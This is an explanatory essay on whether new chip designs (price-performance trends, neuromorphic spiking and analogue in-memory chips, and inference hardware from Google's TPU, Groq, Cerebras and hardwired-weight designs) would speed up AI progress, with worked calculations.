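A gain in performance per dollar is easier to judge as a number of months or years. If something grows by a factor of g each year, it takes t years to grow k-fold, where

t = ln k / ln g

and ln is the natural logarithm. A chip that delivers the k-fold gain at once therefore brings progress forward by t years. The conversions below are simple arithmetic on Epoch AI's growth rates. Epoch AI did not make them itself.

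Chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 had an average price-performance score of about 2.3. At the TPU v6e's score of 5.88, the same money would have bought 2.5 times as much performance. Price-performance grows 49% a year, so a gain of that size takes about 2.3 years, or 1.8 to 3 years given the uncertainty in the growth rate. But the computation used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, so it increases 2.5-fold in only about seven months.

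| Gain | At the growth rate of price-performance (1.49× a year) | At the growth rate of new computing capacity (2.5× a year) | At the growth rate of frontier training computation (5× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.6 years | 8 months | 5 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2.3 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 5.8 years | 2.5 years | 17 months |
| 100-fold | 11.5 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

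The first column of times shows how long it would have taken for an average dollar to buy the same performance anyway. The last column shows how much sooner a leading developer could reach a given amount of training computation. The two differ so much because most of the growth in training computation comes from higher spending rather than better chips. If chips stopped improving but training budgets kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase in training computation would take 22 months instead of 17.

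Several measures of computing capacity also grow much faster than price-performance. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in new capacity is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that total installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Leading developers have been increasing their share of it. Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

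Budgets can't grow this fast forever. If they levelled off, a leading developer's computation would grow only through better price-performance, and the 2.5-fold gain would equal 2.3 years of growth instead of seven months. Something similar happened between 1960 and 1990. Moravec describes how general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold in that period while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about one million instructions per second. Funding was tight and more groups shared it, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A better chip would have helped them far more than it helps a company that can buy twice as many GPUs next year.

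The gain is smaller still if only some buyers switch. When a chip that delivers k times the computation per dollar takes a share s of spending, total computation rises by a factor of 1 + s(k − 1). A chip ten times better that takes 10% of spending raises the total only 1.9-fold, equal to about five months of growth at the pace of frontier training. It would then do more than half of the world's AI computing. The TPU v6e took under 3% of spending at the end of 2025 and raised average performance per dollar by about 4%, equal to about six weeks of growth in that average.

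However, this dilution applies to the world as a whole. A developer that moved all its training to the better chip would get the full tenfold gain, and one such developer is enough to advance the frontier. Market averages are a poor guide to what a company could achieve by designing a much better chip and keeping it for itself.

### What the trend can miss

Three years is a short record, especially when it contains only one big change of chip generation. A line fitted in mid-2024 would have shown performance per dollar growing 6% a year, which implies a doubling time of 12 years. Epoch AI's interval reflects the uncertainty in fitting a line to these 12 quarters, but not the chance that the next generation will be unlike the last. The study also leaves out some of the more unusual designs, including those of Groq and Cerebras, two American companies whose chips keep weights in fast on-chip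 memory.

The century-long curve has a different weakness, which is that Kurzweil chose famous machines, and machines become famous by succeeding. A curve through them smooths over long delays and abandoned technologies, and it can hide a jump that mattered a great deal for one kind of work. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, made such a jump. Moravec estimated that its special chips, which were useless for anything but chess, made it equivalent to a computer of three million MIPS (million instructions per second) at chess, compared with about a thousand MIPS for other work. At the one-year doubling time he saw in the late 1990s, that is a lead of over 11 years. The general trend would therefore have given a poor forecast of when a computer would win.

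In *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, Shafiq and Biewer (2026) argue that a single trend line made sense while nearly all AI chips were GPUs or close relatives. Newer designs face different bottlenecks. A chip that keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory is limited by how much memory fits on it and how many chips can work together, so the history of GPUs is little help in predicting when it will improve. They want forecasters to model each type of chip separately and work out what removing its main bottleneck would do. But they concede that GPUs will probably dominate until 2028 and that extending the current trend until then may not cause large errors.

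Shafiq and Biewer also point to faster chip design, which could change the growth rate itself. Nvidia's chief scientist says an AI tool now adapts the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process overnight, a job that used to take eight people about ten months. If AI shortened the whole design process this much, companies could afford to make specialised chips for more purposes and improve them more often. The conversion into time would then understate the effect, because it assumes a single jump followed by the old rate of growth. So far, though, the tool speeds up only one step in a long process, and faster design would not reduce the time needed to build a factory.

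Price-performance is also a poor guide to how much useful work users get per dollar. It counts peak operations, but Shafiq and Biewer report that well-tuned workloads typically use only 35% to 50% of the peak, and others as little as 10% to 20%. A chip with the same price and peak that used twice as much of that peak would double the useful work per dollar without changing the price-performance trend. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which presents an older Epoch AI series, notes that the measure also leaves out electricity and cooling.

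Like effective compute, the trend also doesn't measure how quickly a chip responds. In an example from Dean's forecast, 1,000 of his imagined 2027 inference chips could run either 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The second arrangement produces about 15 times less text, but each copy runs 30 times faster. Dean switches from operations to memory bandwidth when he estimates how fast AI researchers could work.

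The trend doesn't help answer Hooker's question of which ideas succeed. A chip that ran irregular networks ten times better than a GPU, but did ordinary matrix multiplication slightly worse, would count as a small step backwards. Kurzweil himself called enough computing power necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, and expected the rest to come from software and from studying the brain.

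Finally, a better price helps only buyers who can get the chips. In Epoch AI's data, spending on the TPU v6e never exceeded about $3 billion a quarter, while spending on the less cost-effective GB300 reached $32 billion. Factories could not have made enough TPUs if buyers had suddenly switched. Yet shortages might make a better design more valuable. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that supply bottlenecks will slow the growth of global AI computing from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. At the 2031 rate, a 2.5-fold gain would equal about four years of growth instead of one, provided the new chip avoided the bottleneck limiting the others.

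## The view that brain-like chips would bring large gains and new abilities

Price-performance measures how many operations a dollar buys, but neuromorphic engineers hope to avoid most of those operations. Their model is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of what a leading AI chip draws. Intel's *Exploring Neuromorphic Computing for AI* (2019) says the company expected spikes to bring energy efficiency, fast responses and rapid learning. Energy efficiency matters mainly for the pace of AI progress, because it could make computation cheaper or more plentiful. Fast responses and rapid learning matter more for the kind of AI people build, since the weights of today's language models don't change after training.

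### How a spiking chip works

Each unit in a spiking neural network keeps a running total called the membrane potential, after the voltage across the membrane of a nerve cell. Incoming spikes raise or lower the total, and between spikes it leaks away. The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In discrete time steps, its equation is

V(t) = λV(t − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ(t)

where V is the potential, λ is the fraction that survives from one step to the next, and wᵢ is the weight of input i. The term sᵢ(t) is 1 if that input spikes at step t and 0 if it doesn't. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike of its own and V returns to zero.

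For example, a neuron could have a threshold of 1, a λ of 0.8 and two inputs, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with a weight of 0.4.

| Step | Input spike | Potential left from the step before | Potential after input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.60 | none |
| 2 | none | 0.48 | 0.48 | none |
| 3 | B | 0.38 | 0.78 | none |
| 4 | none | 0.63 | 0.63 | none |
| 5 | A | 0.50 | 1.10 | spike, then reset to 0 |

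If the same three spikes had arrived five steps apart, the potential would have peaked at about 0.8 and the neuron would not have fired. The timing of spikes therefore carries information. *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Future of AI?* describes a slightly more complex neuron model in Intel's research chip Loihi, where incoming spikes first produce a current, which then drives the potential.

Because a spike is either present or absent, the chip can look up a weight and add it instead of multiplying, and it does almost nothing where no spike arrives. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, an ordinary network does a million multiply-and-add operations to pass on one set of signals. If only 20 of the neurons in a spiking network fire in a given step, the neuromorphic chip does 20,000 additions, or 50 times fewer operations.

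But one spike carries very little information, so a spiking network often spreads a single input over many steps. Over 20 steps the chip does 400,000 additions, and its advantage shrinks to 2.5 times. If 100 neurons fire at each step instead of 20, it does two million additions, twice as many as the ordinary network. The energy saving thus depends on neurons firing rarely, as they do in the brain. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of what AI engineers can still learn from biology, puts the brain's average at 0.7 spikes per neuron per second, although each neuron receives about 4,200 spikes in that time.

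Spikes are also why these chips keep memory beside computation. A spike can arrive at any moment and require any neuron's weights, so the chip can't fetch them in large planned blocks. Each spike also uses a weight for only one addition, and fetching that weight from a separate memory chip would take far more time and energy than the addition. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who founded the field, estimates in *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022) that sending a signal off the chip multiplies the time it takes by at least 100 and the energy by at least 1,000. Neuromorphic chips therefore consist of many small cores, each holding the weights and potentials of its own neurons, and the signals between cores are mostly spikes.

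But on-chip memory takes up a lot of space. The first Loihi held 130,000 neurons on 60 square millimetres of silicon, and its successor holds a million on 31. In *An Interview with Intel Lab's Mike Davies* (Cutress, 2021), Davies, who directs Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, said that neuromorphic computing needs tiny transistors more than almost any other design does. Without them, even a modest job can take hundreds of chips. Intel built one system from 768 first-generation Loihi chips.

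### Arithmetic with currents

Loihi is a digital chip. Analogue in-memory computing is a separate idea, and engineers can use it with or without spikes. It relies on two laws of electricity. By Ohm's law, the current through a memory cell equals the voltage multiplied by the cell's conductance, which is the inverse of its resistance. By Kirchhoff's law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. A column of cells that share a wire therefore carries the current

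I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

where the conductances G stand for the weights and the voltages V for the inputs.

For example, two cells with conductances of 2 and 5 microsiemens receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts. Their currents are 0.2 and 1.0 microamps, so the wire carries 1.2 microamps. If 0.1 volts represents the number 1, the total current represents 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 12. Ideally, a column of 1,000 cells takes no longer than a column of two, and all the columns work at once.

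However, the cells are not precise. If the second cell has a conductance of 5.25 instead of 5, the answer is 12.5. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) reports that such devices differ from one another, that the same device varies from one use to the next, and that some leak. Random errors partly cancel in a long sum, but the remaining error passes into the network's next layer, and a large model has many layers. Engineers can train the network on the flawed chip so that its weights adapt to the flaws, but those weights may not suit any other chip. That makes it harder to train a model once and copy it to other chips. A few researchers instead use the variation as a source of random numbers for calculations that need them.

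Analogue in-memory chips also use energy to convert their inputs to analogue signals and their results back to digital ones. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells does a million multiplications with only 2,000 conversions, and a larger grid does even more multiplications per conversion. But a longer column has more possible totals, and telling them apart takes a more precise converter, which uses more energy. Meanwhile, shorter number formats have reduced the energy needed for digital arithmetic. Olin-Ammentorp thinks analogue in-memory chips can succeed only if they keep signals analogue throughout or use a code that takes little energy to convert, such as the timing of a pulse.

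### The case for copying the brain

Mead set out the field's central argument in 1990 in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*. He calculated that the brain was a billion times more efficient than the digital chips of the day and 10 million times more efficient than the best digital technology he could imagine, which would need 10 million watts to match one brain.

He wrote that one operation in a digital computer took about a million times as much energy as switching a single transistor. Long wires accounted for a factor of 100, because most of the energy went into charging them. The other factor of 10,000 came from the number of transistors that a typical operation switched. Engineers could recover the first factor on any kind of chip by keeping data close to where it is used. They could recover the second only by using the physics of the device to calculate, for example by letting currents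 add up on a wire.

Mead's example was a silicon retina by Misha Mahowald, which connected each light sensor to its six neighbours through resistors. The voltage at each point settled at a weighted average of the light around it, without a program to calculate it. The circuit then output the difference between each sensor's reading and that average, which sharpened edges and kept the picture usable in both bright and dim light.

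Davies makes a more practical case. He told Cutress that Loihi typically uses about a tenth of a watt when it runs real-world tasks at human speed, and that its sparse activity had already brought very large energy savings. He saw no need to raise "a 1000x improvement" to 2,000x and preferred to make the chip more versatile. Loihi 2 therefore has programmable neurons, including some whose potential swings like a pendulum after a spike. Davies said networks of such neurons could solve the same problems with fewer parameters. He also admitted nobody yet knew exactly which operations a neuromorphic chip should support.

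Kudithipudi and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers from universities, government laboratories and companies, give the broadest statement of this view in *Nature*. They list five advantages over conventional accelerators: memory sits close to computation, sparse spikes carry information in their timing, learning happens locally without sending errors back through many layers, the systems predict their sensory signals, and they work on several timescales at once. The group concedes that engineers could reach the same improvements without looking at biology, but believes that drawing on evolution's solutions would be quicker.

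### From energy to pace

A large energy saving may make computation only slightly cheaper. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of computing, a chip that used none at all would provide only 1.1 times as much computation per dollar. Frontier training computation grows by that much in less than a month. But where a data centre's power supply is the limit, a chip that used a hundredth of the energy would allow up to 100 times as much computation.

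Kudithipudi and colleagues also raise the possibility that sparsity could make each increase in model size bring a larger improvement. That would change the rate of progress rather than provide a one-time gain. They also imagine many small models, each trained for its own task, replacing one very large model. If they are right, the training computation of the largest model would become a worse measure of progress.

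### Learning, reacting and sensing

Conventional training relies on backpropagation, which works backwards from the final error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The chip has to store the network's intermediate results until the calculation reaches them. A neuromorphic chip can instead use a local rule, which changes a weight using only the signals at that connection. One common rule strengthens an input that spikes just before the neuron fires and weakens one that spikes just after. In the example above, A's spike set off the output, so the rule might raise A's weight from 0.60 to 0.62. The chip could do this at any time, including while the system is in use.

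It is much less clear that many small local changes add up to a useful skill. Backpropagation calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the final error, but a simple local rule lacks that information. Olin-Ammentorp finds no method that can select the right weights in a modern language model and update them efficiently and effectively. Kudithipudi and colleagues still list lifelong learning as an open question.

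A system that keeps learning also has to avoid forgetting, because neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new examples. Researchers have partial remedies that run on ordinary chips, such as protecting the most important weights or mixing old examples with the new ones. A neuromorphic chip might make continual learning efficient enough to run all the time, but what's missing is mostly the algorithm. Some developers also wouldn't want a system that keeps learning. Olin-Ammentorp points out that users of a chat service could exploit continual learning to undo its safety training.

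The case for fast responses is stronger. A robot deals with one stream of events, so it can't rely on batching as a data centre does. Some sensors also suit spiking chips well. A pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when the brightness changes, and a touch sensor can send one only when it meets an object. But Kudithipudi and colleagues note that most commercial sensors don't produce spikes, and that losses in the conversion can reduce the chip's savings.

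Working in real time slows training. A robot that learned only from its own experience, for example, would gather that experience slowly. Neuromorphic research mostly works at human speed, on data as it arrives. Asked about chess and Go, Davies told Cutress that the best systems learn from enormous numbers of trials, run much faster than a human could play them. He thought neuromorphic chips could eventually learn this way too, but said it would take more work.

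### Testing the argument from 20 watts

A brain uses far less power than a GPU, but the two also produce results at very different rates, so Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy they use per word. People speak about 200 words a minute. A brain running at 20 watts uses 1,200 joules in that minute, or 6 joules per word. For the models, he uses public measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips and assumes two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people did.

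The comparison counts the energy the brain uses for everything else it does while someone talks, such as seeing and keeping the body alive. Olin-Ammentorp defends this on the grounds that a brain can't switch those functions off. Two other conditions favour the models. Their efficiency depends on serving many requests in a batch, and the comparison doesn't account for how much thinking goes into each word. A model that writes 20 tokens of hidden reasoning for each token of its answer uses about 21 times as much energy per word the user reads.

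As a check, Olin-Ammentorp compares single operations. The brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. He multiplies that by 0.7 spikes per second, divides by 20 watts, and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in his survey fall below 3.5 trillion, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. From the trend so far, he thinks the gap might close within a decade. He admits that treating a synapse as one multiplication ignores most of what a synapse does.

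These figures are hard to reconcile with Mead's. Convergent Science Network's *Neuromorphic & Neuroprosthetics* credits him with correctly predicting that today's computers would use 10 million times as much energy per instruction as the brain uses per synaptic event. That can't be true of AI accelerators if Olin-Ammentorp's estimates are even roughly right. The estimated gap has narrowed partly because chips have improved. The best digital chip Mead could imagine did about a billion operations per joule, and accelerators that reach 3.5 trillion do 3,500 times as many, though their operations are simpler. The gap has also narrowed because Mead rated the brain's efficiency 300 to 3,000 times higher than Olin-Ammentorp does, largely because he assumed that each synapse received ten pulses a second and that the brain used only "a few watts".

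The brain still has a large lead in storage. According to Olin-Ammentorp, a synapse can hold about 4.7 bits, which gives the whole brain 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest accelerator in his survey holds 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less. A data centre can match the brain's capacity with a few hundred or a few thousand chips, but a robot can't carry that many. The brain also doesn't need to move its weights or wait for a batch. But nobody knows whether an AI system would need as much storage as a brain to do the same things.

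The brain also learns with much less energy. Olin-Ammentorp finds that a human body, at 100 watts, uses roughly 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, about as much as training a model with 10 billion weights. He notes that training a larger model can take thousands of megawatt-hours. But a developer can copy a trained model to a million machines, while every person has to learn from the beginning. The brain's advantage matters most for knowledge useful in only one place, such as the layout of a particular house.

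Olin-Ammentorp concludes that neuromorphic engineers should focus on memory and learning rather than more efficient arithmetic, which the chip industry is already pursuing hard. He compares today's AI to a Boeing 747, which moves hundreds of people very well but was never going to replace the carrier pigeon. Among other things, he proposes keeping a model's long-term knowledge in flash memory, which manufacturers can make very dense by stacking it in layers, but which wears out if rewritten too often. More durable memory would hold recent experience. Such a machine might run a large model for one user outside a data centre, more slowly than a GPU but on much less power. It would do more to expand where people can use AI than to speed up the most advanced systems.

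### Arguments that such chips would bring advanced AI sooner

Forecasters don't always mean hardware when they write about neuromorphic AI. The word "neuromorphic" also covers software algorithms, according to Wikipedia's *Neuromorphic*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, uses "neuromorphic AI" for systems that borrow some of the brain's methods, whatever chip they run on. A forecast that neuromorphic AI in his sense will arrive first could come true with systems that run entirely on GPUs.

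In a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, Rager and Webster consider a type of hardware made of nanowires that assemble themselves into networks. A researcher puts a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface, and they settle into a random tangle. The junctions between the wires change as current passes through, which gives the network a short-term memory. Rager and Webster expect investment in such hardware because conventional chips are approaching physical limits, and because in-memory computing might improve speed and energy efficiency by a factor of about 100. Making the networks might not require the clean rooms and precise printing that GPUs do. Many more groups, perhaps even hobbyists, could then build AI hardware, which could intensify the race towards advanced AI and make it harder for governments to monitor.

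They don't estimate how much sooner advanced AI would arrive, and the obstacles they describe are serious. They know of no training method that relies only on the network's ability to rewire itself, and they expect an external digital computer to do the training at first. The networks also mostly lack long-term memory. Since every network is different, a model trained on one would probably not run on another without adjustment, so cheap devices could still be expensive to use. One commenter thought that artificial general intelligence would become "vastly easier" if neuromorphic chips were in wide use. Another asked how competitive the approach was, which the post doesn't settle.

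Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for a breakthrough like AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. It got 15.3% of the images wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and its success persuaded the field to build much larger networks. AlexNet ran on just two GPUs, so they suggest that a small neuromorphic system could also start a boom. But those GPUs were already on sale to gamers, and the training method was decades old. Neuromorphic computing has neither a mass market nor an equally proven method. In *What Is Holding Back Neuromorphic Computing?* (2023), Davies similarly told Ward-Foxton that spiking networks needed dedicated chips and that training and software still posed problems.

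Kudithipudi and colleagues also compare their field with quantum computing, which attracted billions of dollars partly because Shor's algorithm proved that a quantum computer could factor large numbers much faster than any known conventional method. Neuromorphic computing has no comparable proof for an important problem. Its supporters can cite the brain as proof that efficient intelligence is possible, but not that a particular chip will achieve it.

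Brains and AI systems on GPUs could also have developed separately, each applying similar principles of learning in the form that suits its hardware. GPUs are well suited to dense networks, which developers train on large batches of shuffled examples. A brain has little energy or space but keeps its connections in place, so it relies on sparse wiring and learns from one continuous stream of experience. Some of its mechanisms may compensate for its limits. For example, a brain can't shuffle its experiences as developers shuffle training data, so it needs other ways to avoid forgetting.

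If that is right, luck played a smaller part in the success of today's methods on GPUs than Hooker's argument suggests. Brain-like chips would then offer another way to reach similar abilities, rather than abilities that GPUs can never have. Researchers have explored these chips far less, so they may offer large gains. But they would bring advanced AI sooner only if their development overtook that of GPU-based AI, which has a long head start and is still moving quickly.

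## The view that chips built for language models will speed up AI

Hardware for today's GPU-based AI can also improve without a new kind of network. Several chip companies are designing chips that fit today's language models more closely, without changing the models. A GPU can run almost anything, but that flexibility adds overhead. In *The inference chip architecture map*, damnang2 points out that a GPU running a transformer spends part of its time fetching instructions, scheduling work and launching small programs. A chip that runs only language models can leave out much of this and place its memory where text generation needs it.

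On this view, the chips speed up AI mainly through inference. Training depends mostly on arithmetic, which GPUs already do well. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) surveys the alternatives and finds that GPUs are still the main chips used for training, while specialised chips do best on stable, high-volume work. Inference is this kind of work when the same few models answer millions of requests.

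### Why memory limits text generation

A chip can read weights from memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the formula is

time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

When a chip reads a prompt, it processes all the words together and reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic takes longer. When it writes an answer for one user, it uses each weight once per token, and moving data takes far longer. This gives a simple limit for a single user:

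tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. At that rate, the chip takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights once, which it must do for each token, so it can generate at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

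Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips offer a rough test of this reasoning. According to IFP, an American think tank, the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with a 70-billion-weight model. Its memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so much of the gain probably comes from the larger memory, which can hold more requests in a batch.

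Engineers can raise the limit without a new chip. A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all while reading its weights only once. Epoch AI estimates that good versions of speculative decoding triple generation speed at a given batch size, which would raise the limit in the example from 48 tokens per second to about 140.

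Long documents make the problem worse, because the chip must also reread the key-value cache for every token. Patel and Singh calculate that for Meta's Llama 3 70B, this cache takes 1.3 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes after 128,000. The weights and the larger cache no longer fit together on one H100. Some providers charge 50% more once the text exceeds 200,000 tokens. Reiner Pope, who worked on Google's TPU and now runs the chip start-up MatX, explains this using the times for arithmetic and memory access, in a lecture summarised in *Token economics* (jianyuh, 2026).

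### TPUs, Groq and Cerebras

The TPU specialises in matrix multiplication but keeps its main memory outside the processor, as a GPU does. It multiplies matrices in a grid of multipliers called a systolic array. The chip first loads one weight into each multiplier. The numbers for a token then enter from one side. Each multiplier multiplies the number it receives by its weight, adds the result to a running total from the multiplier above, and passes the new total down and the original number across. The next token's numbers follow one step behind.

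A systolic array uses each weight in its grid for 256 multiplications per load when 256 tokens pass through, but for only one when a single token does, after which the grid is idle until new weights arrive. The design therefore saves time and energy in training, in reading prompts and in large batches. For a single user, it has the same memory limit as a GPU with equal bandwidth.

Groq and Cerebras address that limit by keeping weights in on-chip memory called SRAM, which SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes as extremely fast but not dense. Groq compensates for the low density by connecting many small chips. Nvidia, which now sells Groq's design, lists 500 megabytes of memory and 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each Groq 3 chip. A 70-gigabyte model needs 140 of these chips for the weights alone, and the 128,000-token cache would need another 86.

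Cerebras instead makes one chip out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, the company's WSE-3 chip has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, about half as much memory as an H100, but its bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second is about 6,000 times as high. Two wafers would hold the 70-gigabyte model.

The limit for several chips depends on how they share the work. If each chip holds different layers of the model, a token has to pass through the chips in turn, but if each holds a slice of every layer, they can all read their weights at once. The table applies the formula to the 70-gigabyte model and includes only the time spent reading weights.

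| Chip | Memory per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Chips needed for the weights | Tokens per second if chips take turns | Tokens per second if all read at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 1 | 114 | 114 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 140 | 2,100 | 300,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

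No real system comes close to the largest numbers, because chips that share every layer must keep combining their results. Nvidia divides the time for each transfer into a fixed delay, while the chips coordinate a route and get ready, and the time to send the data. The fixed delay hardly matters with a large batch, but with one user the messages are so small that the delay can take longer than everything else.

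The same delay also slows GPUs. Epoch AI estimated how fast a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, and calibrated the estimate on 111 real runs of K2.6's predecessor. The rack could in theory read all the weights in 0.9 milliseconds. But the runs suggested that such systems reach only 30% of their stated bandwidth and lose about 5 milliseconds per token to other delays. Without speculative decoding, those 5 milliseconds would limit each user to 200 tokens per second, however fast the memory was.

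Groq's solution is to have a compiler work out, before the model starts, which chip will send which piece of data in each clock cycle. The chips then don't have to exchange signals to confirm that they are ready. Each chip also begins sending the first part of a result while it is still calculating the rest.

Artificial Analysis, an outside benchmarking company, tested a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips in Nvidia's own data centre. Running Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, the rack generated 3,431 tokens per second after an input of 100,000 tokens and 3,382 after an input of 10,000, so the longer input did not slow it down. Nvidia says today's most popular agentic tools run at about 60 tokens per second, and claims that the rack was four times faster than the nearest alternative on the longer test. By the formula, reading the weights takes under 1% of the time this rack spends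 on each token, so memory bandwidth is no longer the main obstacle and adding more would barely help.

Gemma 4 is small, though. A model with two trillion weights at 4 bits each would fill 2,000 Groq chips, or about eight racks, not counting users' caches. Nvidia's results for a model of that size are projections. Nvidia proposes to split the work between Groq chips and GPUs. For example, the GPUs can process the prompt and hold the cache while the Groq chips run the parts of each layer that use most of the weights. Or the Groq chips can run a small draft model, and the GPUs can check its predictions.

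Better software can also recover some of this speed on ordinary GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe TileRT, which runs all the steps of generating a token as one continuous program, so the chip doesn't stop and restart between them. It reached 500 tokens per second per user on one server of Nvidia B200s, running a model with 744 billion weights. That is much slower than the Groq rack, but the model was 24 times larger, so the results aren't a direct comparison of the hardware.

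Nvidia responded to Groq by licensing its inference technology, in a non-exclusive deal that Groq announced in December 2025. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq stayed independent. w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) values the deal at US$20 billion. Nvidia had the resulting chip in full production by August 2026. Cerebras has a deal to supply OpenAI with computing capacity, and Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* mentions one between Cerebras and Amazon's cloud business.

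The Groq deal makes hardware more diverse in design but not in supplier. Nvidia now sells its customers two very different designs that they can use for one model. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, the Groq chip works as an accelerator inside Nvidia's existing software, which passes work to it automatically.

### A model built into the circuit

Even SRAM takes energy to read. Building the weights permanently into the circuit could save that energy too, and Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, is developing chips of this kind. The fullest public analysis of this approach is *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, a design study by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025). They laid out circuits for gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and estimated their performance from the layout without building the chip.

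The obvious way to do this is to give every weight its own small multiplier. Liu and colleagues calculate that this would need 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, over 200 times the area of an H100. Since each part of the model has different weights, each would also need its own photomasks, the stencils used to print a circuit onto silicon. The masks alone would cost about $6 billion.

Their alternative depends on gpt-oss 120B storing its weights in 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 3, 5, 2 and 4, and their weights are 2, 2, 7 and 7. The usual method does four multiplications:

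3 × 2 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 7 + 4 × 7 = 58

But the circuit can first add up the inputs that share a weight, and then it needs only two:

(3 + 5) × 2 + (2 + 4) × 7 = 58

A real unit in this model has 2,880 inputs, so 16 multiplications replace 2,880. The chip doesn't have to store the weights, because the region where each wire ends determines its weight. A wire that ends in the "7" region has a weight of 7. The chips differ only in these wires, which run through a few upper layers, so all 16 chips in the design can share 60 of their 70 masks. The wires also hold the weights about 15 times more densely, so the design needs far fewer chips. Together, sharing masks and using fewer chips cut the cost of masks 112-fold.

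Liu and colleagues estimate that the 16 chips would produce 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times as many as an H100 and 85 times as many as a Cerebras WSE-3. But they estimate that throughput per dollar would be only 8.57 times that of H100s, based on three years of ownership with the weights updated once a year.

The two figures differ mainly because the first excludes cost. It compares 16 custom chips with one mass-produced GPU. Design and masks for the custom system are a one-off cost of $184 million, and each change of weights costs another $44.3 million. Nvidia spreads the cost of designing an H100 over millions of chips, while the custom design might run in only a few data centres.

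If the owner never changes the weights, the advantage in throughput per dollar rises to 12.65 times, which is 1.48 times the figure with yearly updates. Two updates would raise the one-off costs by about the same factor, from $184 million to $273 million, which suggests that almost the entire cost lies in design and masks rather than in making or running the chips. The advantage could therefore grow if a company made many copies, but could disappear if it had to replace the model every few months.

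The 5,555 figure also overstates the custom chip's advantage. It implies that an H100 produces 45 tokens per second with gpt-oss 120B. That model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 5 billion of its weights, or less than 3 gigabytes, for each token. The memory limit would therefore allow an H100 to write more than 1,000 tokens per second for a single user, and far more in total for a large batch. Real systems fall short of that limit, but a well-run H100 should do much better than 45.

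The design also assumes that someone will want the same model for years. Liu and colleagues argue that one general language model can do a very wide range of tasks, so the chip no longer has to be flexible. They expect companies to compete more on efficiency and less on what their models can do. Since they wrote, developers have kept replacing their models quickly. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which describes a set of inference benchmarks, lists five successive versions of Kimi, from K2.5 to K3.1. A company that had built K2.5 into a chip could run it very fast, but the model would now be outdated.

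### How quickly inference capacity is growing

Chips that are better at inference have already changed how much AI the world can run, although most of them are GPUs. Li's Inference Performance Index for Epoch AI estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. An agent typically works on a long task and repeatedly returns to the same growing text, so the index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already cached and adds about 1,000 new ones. A chip's score depends on its arithmetic, the size and bandwidth of its memory, its links to other chips and the shortest number formats it supports.

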